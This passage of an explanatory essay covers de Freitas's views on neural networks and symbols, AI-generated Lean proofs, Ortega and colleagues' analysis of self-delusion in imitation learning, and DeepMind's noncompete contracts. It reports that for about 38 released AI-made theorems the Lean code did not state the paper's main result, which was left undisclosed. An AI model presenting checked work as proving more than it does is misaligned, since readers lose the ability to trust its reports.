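Vitor's forecast did badly unless GPT-4o counts as AGI. Marcus's narrower point stands, since five successes don't establish a general ability. But the failures had moved from simple scenes to crowded ones, which looks more like a limit on how many details the model can track than an inability to tell which figure is wearing the lipstick. A symbolic program would have no trouble with the longer list of details, but as far as either man reported, nobody had to add one to the image generator for it to draw the fox correctly.

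### Proofs checked by rules

Mathematics is a stricter test, because one misplaced symbol can ruin a proof. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) says that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". A formal proof is written as computer code, usually in the language Lean. A fixed program, which people wrote and which uses no neural network, then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic.

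Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September an internal Anthropic model produced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof is 13 million lines of code. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with Lean code. It soon withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, over a sign error.

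Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains what a successful check establishes. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement written in the code, and a person still has to make sure that this is the intended statement. Xena gives a version of Fermat's theorem that looks right at a glance:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will accept it as well-formed but reject any attempt to prove it. An expert can usually compare a statement with its intended meaning easily, but sometimes the definitions alone take up thousands of lines. For about 38 of OpenAI's theorems, the Lean code did not state the paper's main result at all, and OpenAI had not said that it did. The paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, came with a formal proof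 of one of its corollaries.

This is about the strongest evidence de Freitas could have that networks can create and manipulate symbols. Lean also fits his phrase "tools in the world" almost literally. Infinite Faculty adds a comparison from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024 DeepMind's system reached silver-medal standard by reasoning in Lean, but it needed people to translate the problems into Lean first. A year later a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold. The later system also had a year of other improvements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping Lean, but it shows that a model can reach gold-medal standard without reasoning in a formal language.

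Marcus can fairly answer that the guarantee comes from the kind of hand-built, rule-based system he had been recommending. *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) said the new model might be a real step toward AGI, or might only be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where a program can check the answers. OpenAI had not disclosed enough to tell. If Lean graded the model's work during training, explicit rules helped teach the network, even though nobody built them into it. In November, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) stressed that Alpöge, a mathematician with expertise in AI, had guided the work for months.

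De Freitas's dismissal of theory is less convincing. Lean exists because philosophers and mathematicians spent more than a century working out what a formal language is and what counts as a valid step in one. That philosophy about symbols gave AI one of its most useful tools. His claim is stronger if he meant only theories of how symbols work inside the mind, since the networks that write Lean proofs draw little on those theories. Silver and Mitchell offer a view of the mind that fits this division of labour, suggesting that symbols let people explain their thinking and keep it in check but are not what thinking is made of.

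Theories of the mind are also meant to explain how people think. Pinker, the cognitive scientist whose 1988 criticisms of neural networks Marcus built on, treats this as a separate question from how to build capable machines. Engineers can build an aeroplane that outflies a bird without explaining how birds fly, and they can build a network that proves theorems without settling whether Fodor was right about people.

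## Later posts on learning by acting, AI's future and employers' power

In October 2024, the month after he joined Microsoft AI, de Freitas asked in a thread on X why reinforcement learning leads to causal understanding and whether an agent needs a notion of self. The answers he posted came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence of his own opinions.

A paper he had helped to write three years earlier is a better guide. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) concluded that a system cannot, in general, learn to act well just by predicting what an expert would do next, because it can mistake its own actions for evidence about the world. De Freitas and Scott Reed were among the 19 authors, and the paper appeared seven months before they and their colleagues released Gato, which learned by this kind of prediction.

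### The prize and the frog

The paper's main example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where it is always opens the right one. A network is trained on many rounds to predict what happens, without being told where the prize is. It can't predict which box the expert will open, but once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize.

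Then the network has to play. It still doesn't know where the prize is, and the expert opened each box half the time, so it picks one at random. Suppose it opens box 1. If it updates exactly as it did when it was watching, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | opened 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 is the probability that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were there, and the 0 is the probability that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 2. The network now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, and it would have done the same if it had opened box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

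The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, and the network's choice did not. The network should therefore treat its own choice as an intervention, which the mathematics of causation writes as "do". An intervention cuts the link between an action and whatever normally causes it. The network would have opened box 1 with probability ½ wherever the prize was, so

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

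This is the right answer, since opening a box at random gives no information about its contents until someone looks inside. But it is right only because the prize was placed before the player chose. If someone put the prize in the chosen box afterward, the correct probability would be 1. To predict the effect of an intervention, the network needs information about what causes what, which a record of past moves and results doesn't always provide.

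### When the error builds up

In the box game, the network discovers its mistake as soon as it sees a frog. A longer game gives the error time to grow. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best but is a little careless, and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. At the start, an imitator that doesn't know the best arm gives each one a 20% chance. Suppose it pulls arm 3. With these numbers, Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities that arm 3 is the best:

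| Result of the pull | Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payout | 82% | 43% |
| No payout | 33% | 8% |

A pull that earns no reward should lower the probability that the arm is the best one. Yet an imitator that treats its own choice of arm 3 as evidence raises that probability from 20% to 33% after a loss. The expert is six times as likely to pull the best arm as any other given arm, so the choice multiplies the odds by six, while the loss only divides them by three. The imitator is then more likely to pull arm 3 again, and each further pull raises the probability more.

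The researchers published three runs of 20 pulls for each method, with arm 1 always the best. Of the three imitators that treated their own choices as evidence, one pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times, another mostly pulled arm 2, and only the third settled on arm 1. The imitators that treated their choices as interventions tried more arms early on, and all three settled on arm 1, choosing it in 14 of their last 15 pulls. Three runs per method only illustrate the pattern, but the calculation above shows why it is not a coincidence.

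The same problem can arise in conversation. The paper opens with an imaginary fast-food chatbot that tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The menu has tacos, so the customer corrects the chatbot, which agrees but goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. Most people who write that cheeseburgers are on the menu have seen the menu, so the sentence is good evidence in ordinary text, but not when the chatbot has made it up. Ortega and colleagues say that a language model should learn about the user's situation from the user's words and not count its own words as evidence.

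They expected the effect to be small when the user's messages are informative, and large when the messages are ambiguous and the model has no way to find out more. They also concluded that training a model on its own output would only confirm its biases. That is a serious warning for a field with a limited supply of human text. It applies less to output that something outside the model has checked, such as a proof verified in Lean, because the result of the check is new information.

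### Why more recordings are not enough

Ortega and colleagues proposed a method of training that avoids the delusion, which they called counterfactual teaching. It works like this in the box game, if the game lasts several turns and the prize stays where it is:

1. The network gives a probability for each move the expert might make.
2. It picks its own move using those probabilities. Say it opens box 1, and the prize is in box 2.
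3. The expert says what the right move would have been, box 2.
4. The network pays the same kind of penalty as in Gato's training, which is larger the less likely it thought the expert's move was.
5. The game continues from the move the network made, and a frog appears.

Over many games, the network learns to ignore its own moves, which are useless for predicting what the expert will say next, and to rely on the frogs and prizes, which are very useful. In an older method called DAgger, an expert also corrects a learner in situations the learner has got itself into, but the purpose was to prepare the learner for situations that the expert's own play would never have reached.

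Counterfactual teaching needs an expert present during training, and a fixed record can't replace one. Suppose the record shows the expert opening box 2 and finding the prize, but the network chooses box 1. The record doesn't show what would have happened next. The researchers can't fill in the rest from another record in which the expert opened box 1, because in that game the prize was in box 1.

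Ortega and colleagues point out that more data would not fix this, even if the collection contained every possible sequence of moves and results, and that the bias persists however capable the network is. In 2021 they described learning to act from recordings alone as an open problem, and thought a solution would need assumptions about the hidden facts the experts had relied on.

This is a direct objection to the strong reading of the 2022 thread, and de Freitas had put his name to it before he wrote the thread. It also gives a clear reason for "on/offline" to be on his list, because learning while acting can supply information that no amount of recorded behaviour contains. A company can use more computation for this kind of learning, but it is a different kind of training from Gato's.

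The objection doesn't apply when the network can see everything that guided the expert, because there is then no hidden fact to be wrong about, and imitation works. Ortega and colleagues thought that many practical tasks come close to this. Gato's designers moved their system in that direction by placing a stretch of expert play at the start of some training sequences. The expert knew what the task was, so those actions are evidence about it. Gato's weaknesses therefore can't simply be blamed on self-delusion.

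### Causes and the self

The paper also suggests an answer to the first question in the October 2024 thread. The usual equations in reinforcement learning treat an action as a setting that the agent chooses, and count only the result as evidence. This is the correct way to treat an intervention, so the agent avoids the delusion without anyone having to add a theory of causation. The agent is in effect running experiments when it opens boxes and sees what is in them, and it learns what its choices lead to. A spectator may learn only that experts and prizes tend to go together.

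But this causal understanding is limited. The agent learns the effects of its own actions in the places where it has tried them. Opening boxes won't teach it who put the prize there. Someone who wants a system to understand causes in general still has to explain how it can use the results of its own actions to learn about causes it has never been able to change.

On the second question, the argument supports only a modest notion of self, in which the agent has to track which events it caused and which came from outside. Ortega and colleagues compare this to how the brain is thought to send a copy of each movement command to the senses, so that people don't mistake their own movements for something happening to them. Scientists have suggested this is why people can't tickle themselves.

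For a machine, a label on each token could do the same job. Ortega and colleagues say it is best to treat a word the model wrote and the same word from a user as two different symbols. This makes learning harder because there are more possible passages. With only two possible words, a three-word passage has 2³ = 8 possible versions without labels and 4³ = 64 with them. Gato's data already had something like a label, since a separator came before every action. However, all the actions were those of experts, so imitation gave the network no reason to treat its own actions differently. None of this requires the agent to have feelings or be aware of itself, and Ortega and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

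### Employment contracts at DeepMind

Few of de Freitas's posts from 2025 and 2026 are available outside X, so there is little reliable record of what he argued in those years about AI's future, including jobs, machine awareness, safety and regulation. News sites quoted one post at length, which was about employment contracts.

On 26 March 2025, de Freitas addressed DeepMind's staff on X. He congratulated them on their new models and wrote that every week one of them contacted him "in despair" to ask how to escape their notice periods and noncompetes, which bar people from joining a competitor for a set time after they leave. According to the text in Dataconomy, they also asked him for jobs because their managers had said this was the way to get promoted. He told them to stop writing to him and to talk to each other and to their leads, whom he held responsible. He suggested starting with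 Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, and Douglas Eck, a senior research director. He said both had told people they were against the practice.

"Above all don't sign these contracts", he went on. "No American corporation should have that much power, especially in Europe." Xataka On's *Google DeepMind Has Made the Dream of Some Employees a Reality* quotes the end of the post, where he called the contracts an abuse of power, "which does not justify any end".

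Former employees had described the terms to Business Insider. According to TechSpot's summary, people working on important projects such as Google's Gemini models often had six-month noncompetes, and senior researchers could have year-long ones. Some spent the time on garden leave, on full pay but unable to work elsewhere. Google replied that its contracts were "in line with market standards" and that it used noncompetes "selectively to protect our legitimate interests". Its wording is close to the legal test in the United Kingdom, where a noncompete is valid if it is a reasonable way to protect an employer's legitimate business interests. Some DeepMind staff had thought about moving to California, which doesn't enforce such clauses.

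The dispute is mostly about what counts as reasonable in a field that moves this fast. One former DeepMind employee asked who would want to hire someone who could only start in a year, and said, "That's forever in AI." Full pay doesn't make up for that if a start-up won't wait. The speed of the field also supports Google's case. A former Google employee told Business Insider that people in the field felt a lead of six months or a year could make all the difference, and a researcher who changes jobs can take much of that lead along. But technical secrets also go out of date quickly, so this argument justifies a short wait better than a long one.

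As a Microsoft executive, de Freitas had an interest in the matter, because weaker contracts at DeepMind would make it easier for his employer to recruit. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* names Microsoft and OpenAI among the rivals that the contracts kept people from joining. But he told people not to contact him, so the post was a poor way to recruit, and former employees' accounts support his complaint that the contracts were restrictive. His advice to refuse to sign was less useful to the people he said were writing to him, since it couldn't help anyone who had already signed.

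The British government later took up the same complaint. Сизов (2026), in *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*, reports that in September 2026 Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter, signed by twenty founders, against noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave. On 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that some companies had gone too far and promised legislation. According to Crane (2026), in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, the legislation's stated purpose is to stop noncompetes from being a "drag on innovation".

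The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government would also look at other restrictions, such as long notice periods. De Freitas had complained about those too. A company that can no longer use a noncompete could still use a long notice period to keep a departing researcher at home on full pay. Later in October, Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* reported that the Budget had given employers little detail about how the government would restrict noncompetes.
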